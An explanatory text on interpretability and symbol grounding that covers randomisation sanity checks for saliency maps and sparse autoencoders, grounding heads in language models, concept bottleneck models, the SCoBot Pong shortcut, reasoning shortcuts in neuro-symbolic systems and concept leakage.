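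The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for networks that solve physics equations, comparing each trained network with five untrained ones of the same shape and with networks trained on other equations. A finding counts only if the trained network scores above the 95th percentile of these comparisons. Shuffling the labels would be too easy a test for these networks, because every smoothly varying quantity passes it.

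Suppose a probe for "red" is right 90% of the time on the robot's network and 88% of the time on a randomised copy. The robot's training then explains very little of the probe's success. A much larger gap would show that training had made the information easier to extract. To test whether the robot uses that information, someone would still have to alter it inside the network and see whether the robot picks up a different object. Even this test can mislead, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that several incompatible explanations can fit the same results.

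### The warning from saliency maps

Comparison with a randomised network became well known through an earlier method, the *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's answer. The simplest kind uses gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for "mug" highlights the mug, the network seems to have tied the word to the right object.

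Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Since a randomised network cannot recognise anything, a map that explains its answers ought to change. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

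In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The Guided BackProp map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. With some other methods, the maps changed more than they appeared to. With integrated gradients, for example, a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers randomised much of the network, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

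Adebayo and colleagues compared the unchanged maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Objects have edges, so these maps highlight what a person expects to see. An auditor can't learn anything about the network's word for a mug from such a map, because the map only reflects the photograph.

Later studies disagree with some of the verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the test images mostly contained one object in the middle. A trained and an untrained network may both respond to that object, in which case similar maps are not the method's fault. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images out of two photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided BackProp now highlighted just the espresso for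 the trained network and both halves for the untrained one, so it passed the check it had failed before. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they think the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check favours noise, because maps score better when they change and a map of random dots changes completely every time. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers already filter out the surface of a lake around a fish, an accurate map should still leave it out. Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured how the network's answers changed. By this measure, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients, the opposite of its ranking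 in 2018.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Studies by Yona and Greenfeld and by Binder and colleagues suggest that the images or the method of randomising may cause a map to fail, so failures need a closer look too. But a map that stays the same after complete randomisation on suitable images is no evidence of what a network has learned.

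The same problem has returned with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a network's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept a person can name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to randomised copies of them. Another language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the trained and randomised models had similar scores.

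Features from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models depended less on particular words in the later layers. The usual scores don't capture this difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, and the interpretability score dropped only from 0.90 to 0.87. On artificial data with known true features, three of four autoencoder designs found just 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. So a feature with a convincing name, such as "red things", may not be one that the network learned or uses.

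### Tracing a word back to the scene

A language model already produces words, so an auditor can test how its surroundings affect those words without building a readout. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, using small models trained from scratch only to predict the next word, not to connect words with surroundings.

The first set of training data came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts also contain notes about the scene, such as a note that a child takes a book from its mother. Wu and colleagues gave every word two separate codes, one for the notes and one for speech. The model therefore started with no link between "book" in a note and "book" in speech, and could connect them only by learning that they go together.

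For the test, the model received a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's unfinished sentence "I love this". In the comparison, the note mentioned a toy instead. The researchers measured the *surprisal* of "book" as the next word in both cases:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word)

grounding gain = average surprisal with other objects − surprisal with the matching object

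For instance, if the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after the matching note and 0.02 after the others, the surprisals in natural logarithms are 1.6 and 3.9, and the gain is the difference, 2.3. A gain of zero would mean that it makes no difference which object the note mentions. Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns, each in ten contexts and against the other 99.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It stayed close to zero in LSTMs, an older design that processes text in one direction and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size state. Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTMs' failure to this compression and to having no way to look up an earlier item by its content.

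A model might get the same result by memorising which codes tend to occur near each other. Wu and colleagues therefore checked how well the frequency of such pairs predicted the gain for each noun. In transformers and Mamba-2, the frequencies predicted it increasingly well early in training and then less well, while the gain kept growing, so simple counts can't explain the later improvement. In the LSTMs, the link with frequency kept getting stronger but the gain hardly grew.

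Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer that were responsible. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Information flowed most strongly from the notes to the predicted words in layers 7 to 9. They distinguished two kinds of head: *gather heads*, which bring information from earlier positions to the object's position in the note, and *aggregate heads*, which carry information from the object to the position where the model predicts the next word.

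They switched off each kind and compared the result with switching off equally many random heads. These are the surprisals of the correct word at the last stage of training that they tested:

| Heads switched off | None off | Chosen heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads, written notes | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads, written notes | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Aggregate heads, photographs | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

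Without the aggregate heads, the models were much worse at predicting the correct word. Switching off the gather heads did no harm, possibly because the test sentences were so simple that there was little information to gather.

The written notes are a weak substitute for sensing because they consist of words. A model that connects "book" in a note with "book" in speech has linked two symbols, which Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary could also do. Wu and colleagues call this setting a proxy and relate it to research on how models bind symbols together.

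The experiment with photographs comes closer to sensing. The model received dialogues about pictures, along with image features from DINOv2, the caption-free network in Vera's experiment. For the comparison, an image generator painted over the object. The gain was smaller than with written notes, but it grew during training in the same way. Switching off about 34 random heads did some damage (last row of the table), but switching off the aggregate heads did about three times as much. Like hiding a region, painting over a book doesn't show which of the book's properties the model has tied to the word.

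In Quigley and Maynard's terms, these experiments provide evidence that the models acquired the heads in training and that the heads now help predict the right word. In the version with notes, the average number of aggregate heads per test sentence rose from 0.07 early in training to 6.71 at step 20,000. Quigley and Maynard discuss a similar case, in which researchers locate a mechanism, watch it emerge and show that removing it does harm. Even then, they would not certify the mechanism's history until someone showed that training had kept it because of its contribution.

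Wu and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model for images and text, and found many heads with the same pattern, but they did not systematically test what happens without those heads. LLaVA's image features, like Cozmo's, come from CLIP, so they already contain some knowledge of language before the language model receives them. LLaVA may also store information about the whole image at positions outside the object, so an auditor who traced only the patches showing a mug could miss part of what the model uses to produce the word "mug".

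## What does an inspectable word let people do?

Quigley and Maynard disabled part of a trained agent to find out whether its behaviour depended on a word. Designers can also build a model so that every decision has to pass through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. A *concept bottleneck* has two stages:

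concepts = g(observation)

decision = f(concepts)

The first stage scores each concept, and the second takes only those scores as input. Suppose the table-top robot uses the concepts "mug" and "wooden" to decide whether an object can go in the dishwasher. Its second stage computes 4 × mug − 5 × wooden − 1 and turns the total into a probability with the logistic formula (all numbers are invented). A mug with a brown glaze scores 0.9 for "mug" and, wrongly, 0.8 for "wooden". The total is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20, so the robot leaves the mug on the table. If a person sets "wooden" to 0, the total rises to 2.6 and the probability to 0.93.

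Koh and colleagues call such an edit an *intervention*. It corrects one decision, but the robot will make the same mistake with the next brown mug unless someone also changes how the first stage detects wood.

An edit like this works only if the decision is based on the concept. If the robot also had a direct connection from the camera to the decision, it could still treat the mug as wooden. Koh and colleagues point out that some networks predict concepts only as a side task, so editing a concept in them does not change the decision. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that even in a bottleneck model, a unit that predicts a concept can also carry other information.

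Researchers can test whether an agent depends on its concepts by switching them off. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes a team of agents that fights battles in the video game StarCraft II and forms its concepts without labels. The team won all ten test battles with every concept switched on. Switching off a single concept reduced that to zero wins for two of the concepts and one win for two others. Ten battles is a small sample, but the effect is large, and it shows that the team needs these concepts. The names the researchers gave the concepts afterwards could still be wrong.

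In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go always beat the program GnuGo. One of its concepts was active in 15.4% of positions. When random legal moves replaced the agent's choices in those positions, its win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for most other concepts changed the win rate by less than five percentage points. The agent's moves in the first concept's positions therefore matter, but random moves at critical moments would hurt any player, so the test reveals little about what the concept means.

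### Predicting what an agent will do

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari video games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions based on these numbers, and another program converts the network into a decision tree, whose yes-or-no tests a person can read.

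At one moment in a skiing game, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is greater than 15 pixels. A person can apply the same tests to a new position and work out the agent's next move.

The list of inputs also lets people make broader predictions. If an agent never receives an object's colour, changing the colour should not affect the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altered versions of the Atari games they had learned to play. When the player's figure in a boxing game was coloured red, the score of an agent that had learned from pixels fell from 99 to −1. No one could have predicted this drop from the score of 99 alone. Across the games, colour changes had very little effect on agents that received objects instead of raw pixels.

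### Finding the cause of an error

The best-known fault that SCoBots revealed is in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The final score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues' pixel-based agent averaged 16.4 and their SCoBot 17.2, while a human player scored 14.6, so neither agent seemed to have a problem. Saliency maps for the pixel-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a good player.

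The SCoBot's decision tree chose moves from the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then examined the game and found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. The vertical positions of the two have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can do well by copying its opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

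To confirm the diagnosis, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects, so the agent had to learn to play without this cue.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based agent | 16.4 | As bad as random play |
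| SCoBot with the opponent in its list | 17.2 | As bad as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | Able to play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The correction barely changed the ordinary score, so the researchers could not have found the fault from that score. Reading the tree let them see what was wrong without guessing, but they could not repair the agent by editing one line. The repair required a new round of training, which took 5 hours and 42 minutes.

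Blüml and colleagues later tested more pixel-based agents in a version of Pong where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make the game easier. The scores of agents trained with two common methods, DQN and PPO, fell from 19 and 18 points to −15. The score of an agent trained with a third method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so the fault is common but not universal.

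Readable concepts do not stop an agent from learning such shortcuts. When Blüml and colleagues changed the games, SCoBots' performance fell by about 20% overall, less than any other type of agent's. But it fell by 30% or more on 6 of the 15 games. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15 changed versions.

The Pong case is also weaker evidence about grounding than about readable decisions. The SCoBots' object lists came from the game's memory, which gives almost perfect positions, so the agents did not have to find the ball in an image. Delfosse and colleagues also tested versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree, with 5% of objects missing and typical position errors of 3 pixels. These versions learned about as well as they did without the errors in every game except Kangaroo.

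### Correcting one word without retraining the rest

Correction matters even more when an agent forms its own concepts, because nobody has decided what they should cover. The system in *Neural Concept Binder* learns concepts from unlabelled images. A network first divides each image into slots, one per object, and each slot into blocks. It learns by reconstructing the image from the blocks, which encourages different blocks to represent different properties, such as shape or colour. A clustering program then sorts the contents of each block into groups and stores typical examples of each group.

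For a new object, the system compares each block of the object's description with the stored examples and assigns it the group of the closest one. The label "H5" means group 5 of block H. This reduces the description from 2,048 numbers to at most 16 group labels, with little loss. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled CLEVR objects named object properties with 97% accuracy from the group labels and 99% from the full description. With only 20 labelled objects, accuracy was 89% from the group labels and 79% from the full description.

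To find out what H5 means, a person can look at examples of it, compare them with examples of H1, or check which other groups are similar. The person can also replace an object's H5 with H1 and have the network draw the result. If only the colour changes, the block probably stands for colour.

A person can revise a concept by editing its stored examples. They can merge two groups that both stand for purple, delete a misplaced example or a whole group, or add examples of something the system has missed. These edits don't change the network's weights, and they affect every later use of the concept, whereas setting "wooden" to 0 helped with only one mug.

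The researchers tested the concepts on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The system learned which objects stood for which digit from up to ten examples per digit, then passed the digits to an ordinary Sudoku solver. A single misread object can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten examples per digit, the system solved about 50% of the puzzles, compared with about 61% for a network that had learned the objects' properties from labels.

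Merging and deleting concepts improved the results substantially, especially when there were few examples per digit, though a simulated human made these revisions. The researchers also had GPT-4 revise the concepts from pictures. Its edits helped when examples were scarce but made the results worse when there were more, because it described objects inconsistently and merged or removed too many concepts.

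### Checking a rule stated in words

The same concepts let a person compare what a classifier has learned with what it should have learned. The researchers trained a neural network to sort images into classes, using only the group labels as input. They then extracted the labels it relied on for each class and looked up their examples. For one class these were C4, H5, K5, O13 and P6. K5 stood for large objects, three of the others for grey ones, and H5 for a mixture of red and grey. These are the rules a person read from the labels:

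| Correct rule | Rule read from the concepts | Missing property |
|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | A large grey object | Shape |
| Small metal cube | A small cube | Material |
| Large blue sphere | A blue sphere | Size |

Each rule lacks one property, so a reader would expect the network to mistake a large grey sphere for a member of the first class. This prediction is only as reliable as the method that extracted the labels, since the network may also use something the method left out.

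In another test, the colour grey was a misleading cue in the training images. Setting the grey concepts to zero reduced the resulting errors more than a standard method that trains the network to give better explanations.

Correcting one word at a time can be hard. Four of the five labels in the first rule involve grey, so deleting only one would probably leave the network's use of grey intact. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correlated concepts may need several interventions, and discusses methods that update related concepts when a person corrects one. In their work on birds, Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by correcting related concepts together, such as all those for wing colour.

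### Do people make better decisions with editable concepts?

The first evidence that interventions help came from Koh and colleagues, who used a program rather than people to replace wrong concept values with the true ones. Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in models trained with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

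The results are less encouraging when people make the corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each with help from a concept bottleneck. Those who edited concepts were right in 78.6% of cases, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The edits usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnosis, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. On images where they edited nothing, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it diagnosed only 70% of the study's images correctly. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that participants trusted the model too much.

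They also had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% when the model was accurate, and from 78% to 81% when it was less accurate. Letting people edit the concepts brought no statistically significant further gain.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger studies, with 705 participants in all. One group of people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. These are the participants' own accuracies:

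| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing a model's answer. Seeing the concepts as well added only a small gain, which was not statistically significant in either study. But concepts helped people resist the model's wrong answers about emails. On those items, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

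About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who did edit reached 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Those who edited may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding participants who never edited made no difference in the email study. They suggest that editable concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. It is easier to agree on whether a sparrow has a striped chest than on whether an email has an "operational tone".

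These experiments measured how well people decided, not how well they could predict the model. Earlier evidence on prediction is mixed. Bogani and colleagues cite studies in which concepts helped people predict a model's answers, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which concepts did poorly at helping people predict answers and at revealing bias.

There is little evidence from users about agents that learn to act by trial and error. Delfosse and colleagues inspected and corrected their SCoBots themselves. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says the most pressing need in this area is for studies of whether people benefit from concept bottlenecks in such agents.

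### What a bottleneck costs

A bottleneck need not reduce accuracy: Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models graded X-rays at least as well as an ordinary network. They were less accurate at identifying 200 species of birds. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck whose two stages were trained together and 24.0% for one whose stages were trained separately, but the separately trained bottleneck gained the most from corrections. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds that had gone with each species in training, the ordinary network's error rate rose to 63%, and the bottlenecks' rose to between 48% and 50%.

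SCoBots scored about as well as pixel-based agents, or better, in all nine games. However, a person who removes concepts that seem irrelevant can remove too much. In the boxing game, SCoBots scored 97 with the full set of concepts and 69 after Delfosse and colleagues removed some of them, including all those that described how the boxers were moving, which may explain the drop.

Labelling can be a larger burden. Koh and colleagues' bird collection had 11,788 photographs and labels for 112 concepts, but an agent that learns by trial and error may pass through millions of situations, too many for people to label. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of labels to at most 500 in three simple environments and 5,000 in the Atari games Boxing and Pong, without any loss of performance. Their program alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. It trains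 several concept detectors and requests labels for the situations where their predictions differ most. The labels in these tests came from the games' own code or memory, so they were more accurate than a tired person's would be. Using GPT-4o as the labeller instead worked in some environments but not in others.

The size of the vocabulary is a compromise between what the model needs and what a person can take in. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to limit mental effort. Furby and colleagues put 22 in a scrolling list for the dermatologists, and cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32. The bird models used 112 concepts.

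But an agent with too few concepts may lack one it needs. SCoBots, for example, have no concept for the layout of a maze, which matters in Ms. Pac-Man. Koh and colleagues mention that connecting the image directly to the decision could make up for missing concepts, but a person who corrected a concept could then no longer be sure that the model had stopped using the old value.

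## Why can an agent succeed while its words mean the wrong thing?

Koh and colleagues trained their bottleneck models on images in which people had labelled the concepts. Such labels are expensive, so many systems are given only the correct final answers and have to learn the concepts from those. This is usual for *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network scores the concepts in an image and hand-written rules turn the scores into an answer. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey first posted in October 2025, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain how these systems can learn *reasoning shortcuts*. A reasoning shortcut is an unintended assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields correct answers.

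### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

The survey's main example is a car that learns from dashcam images, each labelled "stop" or "go". Its rule is that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Nobody tells it which images contain pedestrians, so the network has to learn what "pedestrian" and "red light" refer to by trying to get the actions right. The rule treats the two concepts in the same way.

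The table lists five ways the network could connect the two concepts to the road. The last two columns use an emergency rule that the car did not have in training. The rule lets the car pass a red light but not a pedestrian.

| What the concepts respond to | Clear road | Red light | Pedestrian | Both | Emergency, red light | Emergency, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each to the right thing | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go | Stop |
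| Each to the other's thing | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| "Red light" to either, "pedestrian" to nothing | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| "Pedestrian" to either, "red light" to nothing | Go | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| "Red light" to red lights, "pedestrian" to nothing | Go | Stop | Go | Stop | Go | Go |

Training rules out only the last assignment, because that car would drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. The other four give the right action in every ordinary situation, so training cannot distinguish the intended one from the other three. They differ only in an emergency, when a car that has swapped the concepts, or whose "red light" responds to either a pedestrian or a red light, drives towards the pedestrian. A car whose "pedestrian" responds to either is merely overcautious and waits at red lights.

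Even without emergencies, the concepts can mislead people. If "red light" becomes active for either a red light or a pedestrian, the car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light as the reason. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is active without proving that it stops for actual pedestrians. But as Marconato and colleagues point out, shortcuts are harmless when only the answers matter.

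Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem. The survey describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. The order of the two items doesn't matter, so the agent can swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" and still earn its full reward. The swap can cause trouble when the agent reuses these concepts in other tasks.

### Remappings that preserve every answer

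The formal definition needs two functions. Let g be the list of concepts that are really present in an image and α(g) the list that the network reports. The rules are a function β, which turns a list of concepts into an answer. A remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one list and still satisfies this condition:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

For the car, there are four possible lists, and α can turn each of them into any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 remappings. The list for a clear road has to stay the same, because no other list leads to "go". The other three lists all lead to "stop", so each can become any of those three, and 3³ = 27 remappings fit the training answers. One of these is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts.

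The number of shortcuts grows quickly with more concepts. Suppose the car also has a concept for green lights, and may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight lists lead to "stop", so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. This figure counts the remappings that would fit but does not measure how likely training is to produce one. However, many studies have found networks that learned shortcuts on the standard tests for neuro-symbolic systems.

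Accuracy can't reveal a shortcut, because a network that has one gives the same answers as a correct network on every training example. This is true even with unlimited data that contain every combination of concepts. But estimating the number of possible shortcuts can warn of the problem before anyone trains a network. A program called countrss does this using the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data. Takemura and colleagues propose checking instead whether the constraints allow only the intended meanings.

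An auditor who has some concept labels can compare them with the trained network's concepts. Without labels, the auditor can train several networks and compare their concepts with each other. If all the networks answer correctly but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut, since all the networks may have learned the same one.

### When only the intended meanings fit

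Shortcuts can't arise if each answer follows from only one combination of concept values and the training data cover all the answers. Suppose there are two concepts, each with a value of 0 or 1. The rule "twice the first plus the second" gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations, so an agent must get both values right to answer correctly. The rule "first or second" gives 1 for three of the combinations, so an agent can answer correctly with the wrong values.

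Even when the rule is ambiguous, the right training examples can settle the meanings. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from their sums, and its only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. The survey shows that adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every such misreading. The network then has to read 5 as 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

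The design of the network also affects the number of shortcuts. In another task, the network receives two handwritten bits and has to output whether they differ. If it reads both at once, there are 15 shortcuts. If it reads each bit separately in the same way, there is only one, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

A network may also split its probability among several lists of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that this creates no new shortcuts as long as splitting probability between lists with different answers never makes the system more confident in an answer. If this condition holds and the count of shortcuts is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The condition holds for DeepProbLog, a well-known system that computes with probabilities.

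### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training images. But in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. The 21 concepts in one set of driving data have about two million combinations. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less human work, but they sometimes fail to recognise basic concepts.

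Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts, but some combinations of tasks still allow misreadings. If the network also has to say whether the first digit is larger than the second, this rules out the misreading of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 above, but the network can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend multiplying the digits as the second task instead. They write that this leaves only the correct reading, but the network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, since neither the sum nor the product depends on the order. All three tasks together leave a single reading, but someone then has to supply three answers for every example.

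Developers can also train a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. If the first network classifies both 3 and 5 as "4", the second lacks the information to redraw the right digit, so training discourages this error. This training doesn't discourage swaps, because a network that always classifies 3 as "5" and 5 as "3" loses no information. Redrawing is feasible for digits but very hard for street scenes, where the network would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background.

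Ensembles flag the concepts affected by shortcuts but leave the shortcuts in place. A method called BEARS trains 5 to 10 networks and rewards them for learning different concepts that all give correct answers. One network might label pedestrians "red light" while another labels red lights "pedestrian". Their averaged predictions are uncertain for these two concepts but confident for green lights, which the networks all label the same way. People can then distrust the uncertain concepts, or label those first.

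A single network usually can't express this uncertainty, because it treats the concepts as independent. Suppose the input shows the bits 1 and 0, and the network has learned to detect that they differ but not which is which. It should give a probability of one half to "1, 0" and one half to "0, 1". If it instead gives each bit a separate probability of one half, it also gives a quarter to "1, 1", even though the bits differ. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this problem with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step. It performs at least as well as BEARS at distinguishing reliable concepts from unreliable ones.

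### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to make a very small number of labels go further. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The *prototype* of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, or simply one point if there is one example. The probability of a concept depends on the distance d from the new image to its prototype:

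p(concept) = exp(−d²) ÷ sum of exp(−d²) over all competing concepts

For example, if an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3" and 3 from the prototype for "5", and there are no other candidates, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The network also trains on the unlabelled images, where it has to satisfy the rules. Each adjustment depends on both the rules and how close the image already is to each prototype, which makes it harder for the network to satisfy the rules with concepts that ignore the labelled examples.

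Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to several systems, including DeepProbLog, and tested them on three tasks. In the first, the network learns digits from the sums of a limited set of pairs. In the second, it learns shapes and colours from patterns of geometric figures. They labelled one image per concept for these two tasks and 126 images for the third, which uses real driving scenes. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores for the concepts. A perfect score is 1, and scores fall when the network misses a concept or applies it wrongly.

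| Training | Digits | Shapes and colours | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| With pretraining on the labelled images | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| With prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The prototypes clearly caused the large improvement on digits, since pretraining on the same labels and more than 150 altered copies of the images did much worse. For shapes and colours, pretraining did nearly as well as the prototypes, so most of the gain came from having labels at all. For driving, the score doubled but was still very low at 0.16, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. However, the network merged different concepts much less often.

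On the digits, DeepProbLog scored only 0.07 with image redrawing and 0.01 with labels for every image that contained a 4 or a 9. It scored 0.98 with both remedies and a third, which encourages the network to use all of its concepts. Another system scored only 0.35 with the same combination, but 0.98 with prototypes.

Prototypes depend on having a labelled example of each concept. With one concept unlabelled in the shapes task, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and with two it fell to 0.42. The method also assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which may not hold for street scenes. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, none of the remedies tested on the driving data removed all the shortcuts.

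### Concept scores that carry extra information

Even a concept with accurate labels may not mean only what its name suggests. Suppose the dishwasher robot gives plastic cups a score of 0.02 for "wooden" and metal cups a score of 0.06. Both scores are correct in the sense that neither cup is wooden. But the second stage of the bottleneck can learn that 0.06 indicates metal, and base its decision on a material for which the robot has no concept. Researchers call this *leakage*. A concept leaks if its score shares more information with the final answer than the true value of the concept does:

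I(score; answer) > I(true value; answer)

Here I is mutual information, which Oates's robot used to link words to sensors. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted scores. If the second predicts the answer better, the scores contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with the true concept values and checks whether the model becomes less accurate, as it should if it relied on the extra information. A "label-free" bottleneck, which learns its concepts without human concept labels, leaked strongly. For this model, the test replaced each score with the average score of training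 images with the same concept label. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. The concepts in an ordinary bottleneck leaked information about the answer (0.052), and those in ProbCBM leaked about twice as much (0.108). ECBM scored only 0.002 because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image.

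Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model without the concept "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles unless the information reaches the decision another way. Leakage can be benign if training also requires the model to answer correctly when a person has set every concept to its true value, so that corrections still work. Critics object that a person who reads the concepts can then no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list never explains every answer, with or without leakage. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a tool, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the robot's word "wooden" means, because the score for "wooden" still depends on more than whether the object is made of wood.

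### Predicting the colour of a hidden tail

A concept can also depend on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to look for the pixels that a concept bottleneck model used to predict bird concepts. The map for a wing concept highlighted the entire bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. The paper warns that saliency maps may be unsuited to this purpose.

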